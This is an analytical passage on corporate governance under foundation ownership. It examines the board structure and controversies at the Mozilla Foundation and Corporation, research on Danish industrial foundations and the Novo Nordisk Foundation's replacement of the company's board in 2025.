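In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the Mozilla Foundation promised that all income would serve its goals, whether the foundation or the company kept it, and that employees would get no stock options. Nobody at Mozilla could grow rich from a rising share price, whereas OpenAI's employees could later hold claims on their company's profits.

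The foundation's board appoints the company's directors. The Mozilla Foundation's *Bylaws of M.F. Technologies*, which date from before the company took its present name, defined the company's primary purpose as advancing the foundation's objectives. Under these bylaws, the foundation, as sole shareholder, elected the directors every year and could remove the whole board without giving a reason. Between elections, though, the remaining directors could fill most vacancies.

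No outsider has similar power over the foundation's board. The foundation has no members, and the blog post *Mozilla Foundation has no members* complains that even regular code contributors have no voice in its decisions.

The two boards overlapped from the start. In 2005 Baker was president of the company and sat on both boards. Eich sat on the foundation's board while he was the company's chief technology officer. Two of the foundation's five directors were therefore executives of the company they were supposed to supervise.

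### How search money reaches the foundation

A search company pays Mozilla Corporation to make its search engine the default in Firefox, and Mozilla records this money as royalties. Mozilla Corporation pays for Firefox's development and pays the foundation to use its brands.

According to Mozilla, the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the company and other Mozilla entities in 2023. That was more than twice the $7.8 million it raised from donations and grants, but less than 4 per cent of the royalties Mozilla as a whole received that year. The table gives combined figures for the foundation and its subsidiaries, from the foundation's accounts for 2014, 2022 and 2023.

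| Year | Royalties | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $306m | $255m |
| 2014 | $323m | $267m |
| 2021 | $528m | $1,054m |
| 2022 | $510m | $1,198m |
| 2023 | $495m | $1,336m |

Mozilla Corporation's spending on Firefox also serves the foundation's purpose, so its small payment to the foundation is easier to defend than it would be if the company existed only to generate income. It is harder to say how much the company should save. Mozilla's net assets grew about fivefold between 2014 and 2023, and the company seems to hold most of them. The foundation's own tax return for 2024 reported net assets of $117.5 million, according to Nonprofit Explorer, a database of charities' tax returns.

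### The directors who left in March 2014

On 24 March 2014 the company's board announced that Eich would become chief executive. He had been its chief technology officer for years and had created JavaScript, the programming language that runs on most web pages. In the announcement, Reid Hoffman, a board member and co-founder of LinkedIn, called him "uniquely equipped" to lead Mozilla.

Three directors left around the same time. Gary Kovacs and John Lilly were both former chief executives of Mozilla, and Ellen Siminoff ran an online education company. The Wall Street Journal reported that all three resigned over the choice of Eich. According to Telecompaper's *Mozilla board members resign on CEO appoinment* (2014), the newspaper's unnamed sources said the directors wanted an outsider with experience in the mobile industry. Mozilla was trying to establish Firefox OS, its phone operating system,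 and an outsider could have balanced the skills of Mozilla's two founders. Silicon UK's *Mozilla Denies Board Member Mutiny Over Its CEO Choice* adds that the three reportedly lacked confidence in Eich's abilities.

Mozilla disputed this. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson told Ars Technica that two of the directors had been planning to leave for some time. One had been planning to since January, and the other had intended to leave when the search ended, "regardless of the person selected". Mozilla's *FAQ on CEO Resignation* (2014) identified the two as Kovacs and Siminoff. Kovacs had been working for AVG, a security software company, since the previous July.

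Mozilla's denial is compatible with part of the newspaper's account. Mozilla said that Lilly had not resigned over Eich's personal beliefs, but it did not give Lilly's reason, so he may have opposed Eich's appointment on business grounds. Kovacs and Siminoff could have planned to leave and still preferred another candidate.

News reports described the three as half of a six-member board, because Baker, Hoffman and Katharina Borchert, a German media executive, remained. But Mozilla said Borchert joined after Eich's appointment to fill an empty seat. If there were no other directors, the board that chose him had five members, and the three who left were a majority that could have blocked him. The reports do not say how they voted, but it is unlikely that all three were still on the board and voted against him.

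### The protest over Eich's donation

The public protest, by contrast, was over $1,000 that Eich had given in 2008 to the campaign for Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California. The Los Angeles Times reported the donation in 2012, when he was already a senior executive, but it attracted far more attention after he became chief executive.

Press coverage began the day after Eich's appointment. CREDO, a phone company that funds progressive groups, organised a petition for his resignation. The dating site OkCupid asked its users to boycott Mozilla and made its pages harder to reach from Firefox. On 1 April Eich called Baker to say he was resigning, and Mozilla announced his resignation two days later.

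Many people believed that the board had dismissed Eich. Mozilla says that it never asked him to leave and that directors invited him to stay in another senior post. Baker (2014) supports this account in *The Last Two Weeks*, though she was not a neutral witness. She describes employees who spent whole days answering angry messages and violent threats. Under the company's original bylaws, a majority of its directors could have removed Eich at any time. He may well have resigned voluntarily, but by then he could hardly do the job.

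Employees played a smaller part in Brendan Eich's resignation as Mozilla's CEO than some accounts suggest. MPR News' *Mozilla CEO resigns after furor over gay rights* (2014) reported that his appointment had "infuriated many employees and users". Mozilla counted fewer than ten employees who publicly called for his resignation, none of whom reported to him directly, and said most staff comments were favourable. Others may have kept their objections private, but there was nothing like the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023. Staff mattered mostly because the protest made their work so difficult.

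Mozilla's response also blurred the line between the foundation and the company. Although the dispute concerned the company's chief executive, Baker published a statement on 29 March supporting same-sex marriage on behalf of both organizations. She later wrote that she had made the decision herself and that it had surprised people at Mozilla, who would normally have discussed it first.

Baker describes no decision by the foundation's board during the crisis, although that board had the power to replace the company's directors. It had good reason to stay out, since choosing a chief executive is the company board's job. But Baker could not have given the foundation an independent view of how the company was handling the crisis.

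The boycott had no obvious effect on Mozilla's finances. Royalties rose by about 6 per cent in 2014, though long-term search contracts may have hidden any early loss of users. The more lasting effect was on Mozilla's leadership. After Eich left, the senior executives reported directly to Baker, and she led the search for his successor.

### Baker's two jobs

Baker became chief executive of the company again in 2020 while still chairing the foundation, which was the company's only shareholder. A company director who wanted to challenge her would have known that she helped decide who kept a board seat. Nobody has shown that this silenced any director, but it made the foundation a weak check on her.

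Baker's pay became the main complaint. In August 2020 the company cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. Her pay rose from about $2.5 million in 2018 to about $6.9 million in 2022, while Firefox was losing users to other browsers. She had earlier defended Mozilla's executive pay as far below what comparable technology companies offered. The comparison has some merit, because executives elsewhere receive much of their pay in shares, which Mozilla cannot offer.

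The rule against distributing profits does not settle a dispute over pay, so someone independent has to judge whether the pay is reasonable. At Hershey, the attorney general eventually negotiated limits on the trustees' fees. At Mozilla, the company's directors were responsible for judging pay. The foundation appointed those directors, and Baker chaired the foundation.

In February 2024 Baker stepped down as chief executive, and Laura Chambers, a member of the company's board, took over. *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy* (Brady, 2024) reported that Baker would concentrate on AI and internet safety as the foundation's chair. Thurrott's *Mitchell Baker Steps Down as Mozilla CEO* quoted her explanation that the business and the wider mission each needed "dedicated full-time leadership", much the same argument that critics could have made against her holding both jobs.

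The disputes continued after the change. Under Chambers, the company cut about 60 more jobs within days. In June its chief product officer, Steve Teixeira, sued, alleging that Mozilla had discriminated against him after his cancer diagnosis. Mozilla denied the allegations. Any employer can face such a lawsuit, and the allegations alone are not evidence that foundation ownership failed.

The social-media user BohwaZ later noticed that the foundation's tax filing listed Baker's 2024 pay as $6.2 million, though she had been chief executive for only about six weeks of that year. He thought it was either an error or a very generous salary. The figure could also include bonuses from earlier years or a payment for leaving, so it does not by itself show that the board overpaid her.

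Late in 2024 the foundation laid off 30 per cent of its staff and closed its advocacy division, according to a TechCrunch headline that BohwaZ shared. The foundation spent $41.2 million that year and took in $37.2 million, but its net assets were almost three times its annual spending, and the company had much larger reserves.

The foundation could have asked its company for more money, since there were no outside shareholders to object. The cuts were therefore partly a choice about priorities, like the Scott Trust's sale of the Observer. Mozilla had reason to keep its reserves in case it lost its search income, but the cuts fell on campaigning, which was part of the foundation's mission and earned no money.

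### New boards and a new owner

In early 2025 Baker left both boards. Nicole Wong, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, became chair of the foundation, and Kerry Cooper, a retail executive, became chair of the company. Mozilla said that 40 per cent of the directors across its boards had joined since 2022. Mark Surman, who had run the foundation for fifteen years and was now Mozilla's president, set up and chaired a council of the chief executives of all Mozilla's organisations.

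By then Mozilla had several other businesses, including the email program Thunderbird, a venture fund and an AI start-up. It created another nonprofit, Mozilla.org, to manage them together. Mozilla.org became fully operational in June 2026 and now owns the operating companies and the trademarks. According to Mozilla, the foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's directors and receives an annual grant from it.

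The foundation has kept ultimate control, but there is now a body between it and the company. The foundation also depends for much of its money on a grant from Mozilla.org, which it is supposed to oversee. In principle Mozilla.org could reduce the grant if the foundation became troublesome, though the foundation could respond by replacing most of Mozilla.org's directors.

In practice, many of the same people would be on both sides of that argument. The table compares the boards Mozilla listed in 2026 for the foundation, for Mozilla.org and for the company.

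| Person | Foundation board | Mozilla.org board | Company board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicole Wong, Zain Habboo, Edwin Macharia, Alondra Nelson, Helen Turvey | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mark Surman | Yes | No, but he is its president | Yes |
| Kerry Cooper, Kristin Skogen Lund | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bob Lisbonne, Jane Silber | No | Yes | No |
| Laura Chambers, Jambu Palaniappan, David Parry-Jones | No | No | Yes |

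Five of the foundation's six directors also sit on Mozilla.org's nine-member board, where they form a majority. This makes it hard for Mozilla.org to defy the foundation, but it also means the foundation's board is mostly reviewing its own members' decisions. The Hershey school's managers are in the same position when they approve how the trust company votes its shares.

The foundation and the company are more separate than they were under Baker. Only Surman sits on both boards, and he neither chairs the company's board nor runs the company. But he runs Mozilla.org, and he sits on the board that chooses most of the directors who supervise him there. He is also on the company's nominating committee. The new structure therefore concentrates some power in Surman, though less than Baker had.

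Some people have also moved from supervising Mozilla to managing it. Amy Keating and Raffi Krikorian both joined the foundation's board in 2023 and later became executives across all of Mozilla. Chambers moved from management to supervision, becoming chair of the board committee responsible for pay after Anthony Enzor-DeMeo succeeded her as the company's chief executive. She knows what the chief executive's job involves, but she may find it awkward to question a salary similar to the one she received.

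Mozilla's boards made all these changes voluntarily, unlike the trustees at Hershey, so they could redesign the whole organisation instead of adding a rule for each scandal. But voluntary changes are easy to undo. The foundation's directors could again put one person in charge of both the foundation and the company, and no outside party has an agreement that would entitle it to object.

It is too early to know whether the changes improved Mozilla's decisions. The visible results are new directors, separate chairs and fewer people who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards. None of these shows that a director has refused an executive anything. Evidence on whether separate boards help has to come from larger groups of companies, such as those in Denmark. It would be a useful sign if Mozilla publicly explained how its directors set executive pay, or how much the company should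 pass on for charitable work.

### Dependence on Google

Most of Mozilla's revenue comes from Google, which also makes Chrome, Firefox's largest competitor. In 2025 Mozilla Corporation's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. He said Firefox brought in about 90 per cent of the corporation's revenue, and about 85 per cent of Firefox's revenue came from Google. Google therefore supplied about three-quarters of the corporation's total revenue.

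The court had already ruled that Google illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. The government wanted to ban such payments. Muhlheim warned that a ban could put Firefox out of business, which would leave people with fewer browsers. In September 2025 the judge allowed Google to keep paying but barred it from demanding exclusive deals.

Mozilla's argument may well have been right, since Firefox is one of the few widely used browsers not built on Google's or Apple's software. But the foundation exists to promote choice on the internet, and its company was defending payments that had helped a monopolist. The company also had a very strong financial reason to defend them. Neither full ownership by a foundation nor the new boards removed that conflict.

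Google has this influence without owning shares, so the rules that Eldar and Ørberg propose for outside investors would not apply to it. A foundation could still choose to disclose any customer that provides more than, say, a quarter of its company's revenue. Disclosure would not reduce the dependence, but outsiders could then look for signs that it affects the foundation's decisions.

There is no evidence here that Google told Mozilla what to do. A customer may not need to make demands if directors already expect it to reconsider the contract when it expires. After Mozilla dropped Yahoo and signed deals with Google, Baidu and Yandex, its search income fell from $539 million in 2017 to $429 million in 2018, according to *Mozilla's revenue jumped to 828 million U.S. Dollar in 2019*. The drop may have had other causes, but it shows how much a company with few customers can lose in a year.

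Mozilla's savings would give its boards some time to find other income if Google stopped paying. Its net assets at the end of 2023 equalled about 2.7 years of royalties at that year's rate, though it could not necessarily turn all of them into cash. The boards had made little progress in finding other income by then. Subscriptions and advertising brought in $64.8 million in 2023, down from $75.7 million the year before. Mozilla has since bought Anonym, an advertising technology company that says it can measure advertisements without compromising people's privacy. If that business grows, Mozilla will depend less on Google, but its directors will have to decide how much advertising is compatible with a browser that people choose for its privacy.

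## Separate boards in Danish industrial foundations: rules and evidence

Denmark offers a larger test than Mozilla of whether separate boards lead to better decisions. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) drew its sample from an official list of about 1,100 industrial foundations. Danish rules have since moved towards separation, partly because of a banking scandal.

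### The charter and the 2014 act

A Danish founder who gives a company to a foundation cannot take it back. The charter often requires the foundation to keep control of the company, but this requirement can change. When Carlsberg merged with United Breweries in 1970, the Carlsberg Foundation had to own at least 51 per cent of the merged company's share capital. Since 2013 it has needed only enough shares for 51 per cent of the votes, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Our charter*. Outside investors can therefore own most of the company, provided the foundation keeps enough shares with extra votes. A Danish board needs the state regulator's approval to make such a change, whereas the Scott Trust's shareholders can rewrite their company's purpose without such approval.

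The Danish parliament passed the act on enterprise foundations in 2014, replacing a law from 1984. The act requires a foundation board to have at least three members and to control the foundation's assets independently of the founder. The founder and close relatives may not form a majority of the board unless the regulator agrees. Without this rule, a founder could appear to give the company away but keep running it. The rule does not stop the company's managers and directors from sitting on the foundation board.

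The board must also distribute money for the purposes in the charter, though it may first set aside reasonable reserves. The act sets no minimum percentage, so someone has to judge what is reasonable, as at the Hershey school. Low payouts were a long-standing concern in Denmark, as the government's 1982 survey of payouts showed. In 2023 industrial foundations allocated 18.1 billion kroner to charitable purposes, more than half of it for research and innovation, according to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*. A few very large foundations may account for much of that total, so it is not evidence that each foundation paid a reasonable share.

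Hansmann and Thomsen report that Denmark has prosecuted some foundation directors for favouring the company at the foundation's expense. The company's employees had a legal right to elect a third of the foundation board, but they used it at only 21 per cent of the foundations for which Hansmann and Thomsen had data.

### The failed banks and the governance recommendations

For years Danish law required overlapping boards in banking. When savings banks and mutual banks became share companies, new foundations became the owners of many of them. More than half of each foundation's directors had to sit on the bank's board, and the bank's chair had to sit on the foundation's. The people who approved the bank's lending therefore also had to judge it on the owner's behalf.

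Some of these banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and their foundations were partly blamed for not being active owners. In June 2011 parliament reversed the rule. A bank's directors could no longer form a majority of the foundation's board, and one person could no longer chair both. The Hershey trust's chair also chairs the chocolate company, which would be forbidden if the trust were a Danish savings-bank foundation.

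The bank failures are weaker evidence against overlapping boards than they seem. The law had required overlapping boards at all these banks, so there were none with separate boards for comparison. Norway's savings banks had no owners, and Thomsen reports that they earned 0.88 per cent on their assets from 1985 to 2002, compared with 0.32 per cent at commercial banks. The savings banks also came through Norway's banking crisis better because they were more cautious.

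In 2012, a government committee proposed discouraging heavy board overlap in other industries too. The Committee on Foundation Governance took over this job after the 2014 act. It publishes recommendations on a comply-or-explain basis, so each year a foundation must say whether it follows each one and, if not, why not and what it does instead.

The committee recommends that most of a foundation's directors not also be directors or managers of its operating company. On a board of five to eight people, at least two should be independent, and a director stops counting as independent after twelve years. The committee also recommends terms of two to four years, an age limit, annual evaluations and fixed pay. The Hershey settlement of 2016 covered many of the same subjects, but the Hershey trustees cannot depart from a provision just by explaining why.

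Comply-or-explain rules let a foundation that owns one small factory organise itself differently from the Carlsberg Foundation. Their weakness is that a foundation has no shareholders to vote against directors who give poor explanations for not complying, so the only outside pressure comes from publicity and the regulator.

### Measuring managerial distance

Hansmann and Thomsen use the term "managerial distance" for the degree to which a foundation board stays out of running the company and instead judges it by its results. At one extreme, the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's board, and the foundation has no staff or office. At the other, the foundation has its own directors, staff and office, and controls several companies with outside shareholders.

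Hansmann and Thomsen expect distance between the foundation board and the company to help for three reasons. Managers have fewer chances to lobby a board they rarely meet. Directors who sit only on the foundation board are more likely to identify with the foundation than with the company. These directors are also less prone to groupthink and to defending their own decisions. But too much distance would leave the board ignorant of the company, and Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that a board living in Tahiti could govern a Danish company well.

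The measure consists of six yes-or-no questions, each worth one point. The table also shows return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns.

| A company scores one point if | Share scoring the point | Return with the point | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | 41% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| The foundation owns less than all of the shares | 42% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
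| The shares trade on the stock exchange | 13% | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| The foundation owns more than one company | 27% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| The foundation and company have different addresses | 24% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| The charter states a general charitable purpose | 73% | 5.4% | 4.4% |

The index is the sum of the points and runs from 0 to 6. The average company scored about 2. Hershey would get points for its outside owners, its stock market listing and the trust's second business in hotels and amusement parks. It would get no point for board separation, because three people sit on both boards, and none for charitable purpose, because the trust supports one particular school. Its score would be 3, or 4 if the trust and the company have separate offices.

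Hershey also shows how crude the scoring is. The three shared directors are less than a fifth of the trust company's seventeen-member board. Two shared directors would be a majority on a foundation board of three, yet the company would still get the point for separation.

### Distance and profits

Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Each had at least 50 employees, 30 million kroner of assets or 40 million kroner of sales in 2006, and a foundation held more than half of its votes. They left out banks. Their basic calculation was a regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding other factors constant:

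return on assets = *a* + *b* × distance index + effects of size, debt, industry and year

Hansmann and Thomsen estimated *b* at 0.99, so a company with one more point on the index earned about one percentage point more on its assets, a large difference when the average return was 5.1 per cent. Board separation was the most important component and accounted for about two percentage points by itself. Outside ownership accounted for slightly less, and the other components added little once they had allowed for these two.

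Companies did best when a small share of the foundation's directors also sat on the company board. They earned 9.4 per cent on average when that share was up to a quarter, which means one person on a typical board of six. They earned 3.5 per cent when the boards were completely separate and 4.0 per cent when they were identical. Only 7 per cent of the observations came from companies with completely separate boards, so a few weak businesses could explain their low average.

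The national recommendation against majority overlap is a much looser standard. Companies where between a quarter and a half of the foundation's directors sat on both boards earned 4.5 per cent, barely more than those with identical boards. If these averages are a guide, a foundation that moves a few directors to bring the overlap just below half should not expect much improvement.

The link between distance and profit was strongest among larger companies. Among companies wholly owned by their foundations, it was small and statistically insignificant. The study therefore offers little support for separating the boards at Mozilla or the Guardian, which have no outside shareholders, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

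Hansmann and Thomsen also found that the odds of a company changing its chief executive in a given year nearly doubled with each extra point on the index. Low profits made a change more likely when distance was high, but had no significant effect when distance was zero. This fits the idea that distant boards find it easier to remove weak managers, although the data did not separate dismissals from retirements. A foundation can also replace the company's directors, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025.

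### Whether distance causes the profits

Profit might produce distance, because a profitable company can more easily sell shares to outsiders and its foundation can afford a second business and an office of its own. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated the 1998 index for 84 of the companies. Distance in 1998 predicted profits in 2003–2008, but profits in 1998 did not predict later distance. When average returns fell from 5.6 to 4.3 per cent in the financial crisis, the average index rose slightly, from 2.1 to 2.3.

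These tests make it unlikely that recent profits created the distance, but both could have a common cause, such as a capable founder who built a strong company and also designed a sensible foundation. The benefits of both could last for decades. The index hardly changed within any company during the study, so the results mostly come from comparing different companies and do not show what happened when a foundation reformed its board.

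Hansmann and Thomsen reply that foundations mostly arrived at their structures by accident. The directors they spoke to had thought little about them and were open to more distance. This is plausible for board overlap, which may depend on who was available when a seat fell vacant, but less so for a stock market listing, which requires a deliberate decision and a company that investors want to buy.

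American studies have generally found that companies with more independent directors perform no better. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that foundation directors are different because they belong to a separate organisation and think of the company as something the foundation owns. Their evidence gives moderate support to separate boards at large companies with outside shareholders. The reforms since 2011 could provide a better test if someone compared foundations that had to change their boards with those that had already separated them.

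### Foundations as long-term owners

In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues asked whether foundation ownership makes companies more patient. They compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish firms a year from 2003 to 2012. The table gives averages that are not adjusted for differences between the firms.

| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
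|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (standard deviation, percentage points) | 11.55 | 14.95 |
| Firms that closed or merged | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Managers leaving, per firm per year | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Shareholders' money as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Ownership was more stable at the foundation-owned firms, even after adjusting for size and other factors. This is partly because many charters forbid the foundation to sell control.

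More managers left foundation-owned firms than other firms, the opposite of what Thomsen and colleagues had predicted. They explain that the foundation-owned firms were larger, with an average of 817 employees compared with 38, so they had more managers who could leave. After they adjusted for this, foundation-owned firms lost fewer managers than the others.

They treat low turnover as a sign of patience, whereas Hansmann and Thomsen treat the replacement of managers as a sign that a board is paying attention. Both could be right if good foundations keep able managers for a long time and remove poor ones quickly. But neither study could distinguish voluntary departures from forced ones, so low turnover might equally mean nobody was supervising the managers.

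The foundation-owned firms also relied less on debt than Danish firms in general. But Hansmann and Thomsen found no such difference between them and listed Danish companies in 2003–2008, when shareholders' money made up half of the assets in both groups. Using a sample of 411 listed companies, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) argues that foundation control lowers the risk to lenders. However, this caution came with slower growth. Thomsen reports that Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8 per cent a year from 2000 to 2012, compared with 6.7 per cent for others.

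Thomsen and colleagues conclude that foundation-owned firms survive longer. The closure figures, 1.5% for foundation-owned firms and 2.8% for others, appear to be annual rates. If those rates stayed constant, a foundation-owned firm would last about 67 years on average (1 ÷ 0.015) and a firm with other owners about 36 years (1 ÷ 0.028). However, the comparison with family-owned firms did not confirm the lower closure rate.

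These rates also do not support Thomsen's more dramatic claim, in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. A Danish foundation generally cannot dissolve while it can still pursue its purpose, unless it goes bankrupt, whereas the owners of an ordinary company can merge or close it whenever they choose. The difference in lifespans therefore reflects the law more than the quality of management.

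### Successful founders, survivors and Danish taxes

Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so foundation-owned companies may do well because they were good companies to begin with. The samples can also miss failures. Hansmann and Thomsen selected companies by their size in 2006, so their sample omits any that had collapsed before then. They also left out banks, which excluded the best-known failures of foundation ownership.

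The best way to address the selection problem is to follow companies that change owners. Thomsen describes a study in which he and Johan Kuhn compared Danish companies that moved to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not. They found no significant difference in performance afterwards. This is evidence against both the claim that foundation ownership makes companies more profitable and the prediction of standard economic theory that it should ruin them.

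Broader comparisons also give mixed results. Foundation-owned companies earned a higher average return on shareholders' money than companies with many small investors in 1995–2002 (14.5 against 9.1 per cent), but a lower one than listed companies in 2003–2008 (11.1 against 12.7 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant. Large foundation-owned firms have outperformed other large firms, while small ones have underperformed other small firms, so famous examples give too favourable an impression.

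Danish tax law may have added to the selection. Before 1987, a founder could give shares to a foundation without paying inheritance or capital gains tax. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this explains why founders created foundations but not why the companies did well later, since foundation-owned companies paid the same taxes as their competitors. But founders with the largest gains had the most tax to save, so the law may have drawn the most successful companies into foundations.

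The setting may matter in other ways too. Thomsen and Kavadis point to low corruption, reliable courts and high social trust in the Nordic countries, which may discourage directors from enriching themselves. Hansmann and Thomsen accept that norms in a small business community could play a part, but reply that governance still varied with board structure within Denmark. In Germany, however, foundation-owned companies had significantly lower returns on equity than similar firms, perhaps because they employed more people and borrowed less.

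Nine industrial foundations helped to fund some of this research, a fact that the original article omitted and Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2019) added. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, and they published results that did not fit their predictions. But much of the Danish evidence comes from Thomsen and his co-authors, and it would be more convincing if an unconnected group had repeated the main studies.

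### Profits and a safety mission

Even if distance makes companies more profitable, that would not show that it keeps them faithful to a purpose. If a foundation made its company give up profit for safety, the lower return would count as worse performance under Hansmann and Thomsen's method, which has the same limit as Klick and Sitkoff's study of Hershey's share price.

Their theory is mainly about attention to profit. A distant board becomes what they call a "virtual owner", which sees the company much as a profit-seeking investor would. This attitude is useful at an income-generating company such as Carlsberg, but at a company with a safety mission it could make directors impatient with expensive precautions. Two of the index's six points come from having outside shareholders and a stock market listing, which would also increase the pressure to put profit first. The only component about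 the foundation's purpose had no significant link to profits.

Separation could still help a safety mission if directors who sit only on the foundation board feel loyal to the foundation's goals. When its main goal is safety, they should be more willing to overrule managers who neglect it. Hansmann and Thomsen think such loyalty probably explains part of their results, but they could not separate its effect in their data from the effects of less lobbying or less groupthink. They also did not study companies whose foundations wanted them to give up profit.

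Hansmann and Thomsen tested a seventh component, whether the foundation had a manager of its own whom the company did not employ, but dropped it because it did not help to predict profits. At a company developing dangerous technology, it might be the most important component. A board can follow profits by reading the accounts, but safety is much harder to judge from a distance, and independent directors can do little if everything they know about a product's risks comes from the managers who want to sell it.

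## When the foundation replaces the company's board: Novo Nordisk in 2025

In October 2025, seven directors of Novo Nordisk announced they would leave after a dispute with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company. Three and a half weeks later, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair. Danish industrial foundations have a reputation for stability, and BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) reported that observers saw his double role as a test of foundation ownership.

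### The chain of control

The table shows the foundation's stake in Novo Nordisk A/S, held through Novo Holdings, by share class. It combines Novo Holdings' percentages with the share counts in Novo Nordisk's *Shares and Voting rights* (2025), which date from the day the directors announced their departure.

| Shares in Novo Nordisk | Number | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
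| A shares, all held by Novo Holdings | 1,075 million | 24.1% | 76.0% |
| B shares held by Novo Holdings | about 180 million | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| All other B shares | about 3,210 million | 71.9% | 22.7% |

The A shares alone are enough to win any election of directors, which takes a simple majority. Changing the company's articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's annual report. The foundation can therefore block any change to the articles, but with 28.1 per cent of the capital it usually needs outside investors' support to pass one. This gives those investors some protection against new rules, but they cannot stop the foundation from electing new directors.

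### The lost lead in obesity drugs

Novo Nordisk launched the weight-loss drug Wegovy in 2021 and was for a time the most valuable company in Europe. But it could not make enough of the drug, and American pharmacies began selling their own copies. Eli Lilly, an American rival, then overtook it in the United States. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave.

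Sørensen joined the company's board that month, at first as an observer. He had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and the foundation's chair since 2018, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* (2025). Over the summer he pushed the board to choose a successor quickly. In late July it chose Mike Doustdar, who ran the company's international business. In September Doustdar announced that he would cut about 9,000 of the company's 78,400 jobs to save around 8 billion kroner a year.

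The foundation supported both Doustdar and his plan, so the dispute that followed was about the board. The directors, led by their chair, Helge Lund, proposed to add a few people with particular skills and keep most of the existing members. The foundation wanted to replace more of them before the annual meeting in March 2026. "It was a matter of speed and scope," Sørensen told analysts, as Hipwell and Parker (2025) reported in *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*. Lund later told shareholders that the two sides had also failed to agree on "governance principles". The directors may therefore have objected to how the foundation meant to use its power, as well as to the number of departures.

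### Twenty-four days

On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the talks had failed. Lund, his deputy Henrik Poulsen and five other independent directors would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting on 14 November. They were seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders. The eighth, Kasim Kutay, who is the chief executive of Novo Holdings, stayed. Four directors elected by the company's employees also stayed, since the foundation's votes do not affect their seats.

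The foundation did not have to hold a vote to dismiss any directors. The company's board called the meeting itself, and Lund said the board had considered the foundation's "control of the majority of votes". Sørensen said the directors "elected to step down". Both accounts can be true, because the directors may have chosen to leave knowing that they would lose a vote.

The night before the meeting, one of the foundation's candidates, former Pfizer research head Mikael Dolsten, withdrew for personal reasons. The foundation proposed nobody in his place, and shareholders elected the other four. Sørensen became chair, and Cees de Jong became deputy chair. De Jong also chaired Novonesis, the other large listed company that the foundation controls. Britt Meelby Jensen and Stephan Engels, a former finance chief of Danske Bank, joined as ordinary members.

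The new board had nine members. According to the annual report, only two of the five members elected by shareholders were independent, and the board planned to raise that number to at least four from March 2026. In Dolsten's absence, Kutay, who manages the foundation's investments, became chair of the research and development committee. This was an awkward start for a board whose supporters had stressed its new skills, though the foundation intended to add three more directors in March.

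### The foundation's case

Sørensen argued that the old board had been too slow to see how the American market was changing, and so had not pressed the managers to respond. The company had also hired huge numbers of people, then dismissed 9,000 of them. "This is a huge failure," he said on a call, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*. He wanted directors who had run pharmaceutical businesses and could challenge the managers.

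Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said Lars Rebien Sørensen would chair the company for only two to three years. His tasks were to support Doustdar's plan and to find a chair who could lead the company into the 2030s. At the November meeting, he promised to look after the interests of all shareholders and to hear the minority's views.

The foundation had another good reason to act. An investor who loses confidence in a board can sell, but the foundation's charter forbids it to sell control, so its votes are its main remedy. It was also losing money, as Novo Holdings' assets fell from €142 billion to €93 billion in 2025, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price fell, according to BioSpace (2026).

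Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026) reports that the old directors defended their record by citing rises of 129 per cent in sales and 137 per cent in operating profit since 2020. They also said that the company's market value had doubled, even after the slump. These figures do not refute Sørensen, because a board can oversee rapid growth and still miss the start of a decline. Much of the growth also came from drugs that the company had begun developing long before 2020.

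A stronger objection is that the foundation shared responsibility for the failure. Nobody could have joined the old board against the foundation's wishes, and the foundation could have proposed other candidates at any annual meeting. Kutay had a seat on the board, so the foundation could learn directly what was going wrong. Sørensen had chaired both the foundation and Novo Holdings since 2018. If the directors were slow to press the managers, he was probably also slow to intervene.

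### One chair for both boards

The arrangement conflicted with the foundation's own rules. The Novo group's governance principles call for the company to have an independent chair, and they allow a person to serve only on boards that are next to each other in the chain of control. Someone may sit on the boards of the foundation and Novo Holdings, or of Novo Holdings and Novo Nordisk, but not of the foundation and Novo Nordisk. The foundation's board suspended both rules for Sørensen in *Novo Group Governance Principles Temporary Exceptions*, saying this was necessary for the foundation to be a "responsible, relevant and capable owner".

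Publishing the exceptions was better than ignoring the rules, because outsiders can see what the foundation gave up. But a rule doesn't protect anyone else if the foundation can suspend it whenever it is inconvenient. The Danish ban on one person chairing both the foundation and the company applies only to savings-bank foundations.

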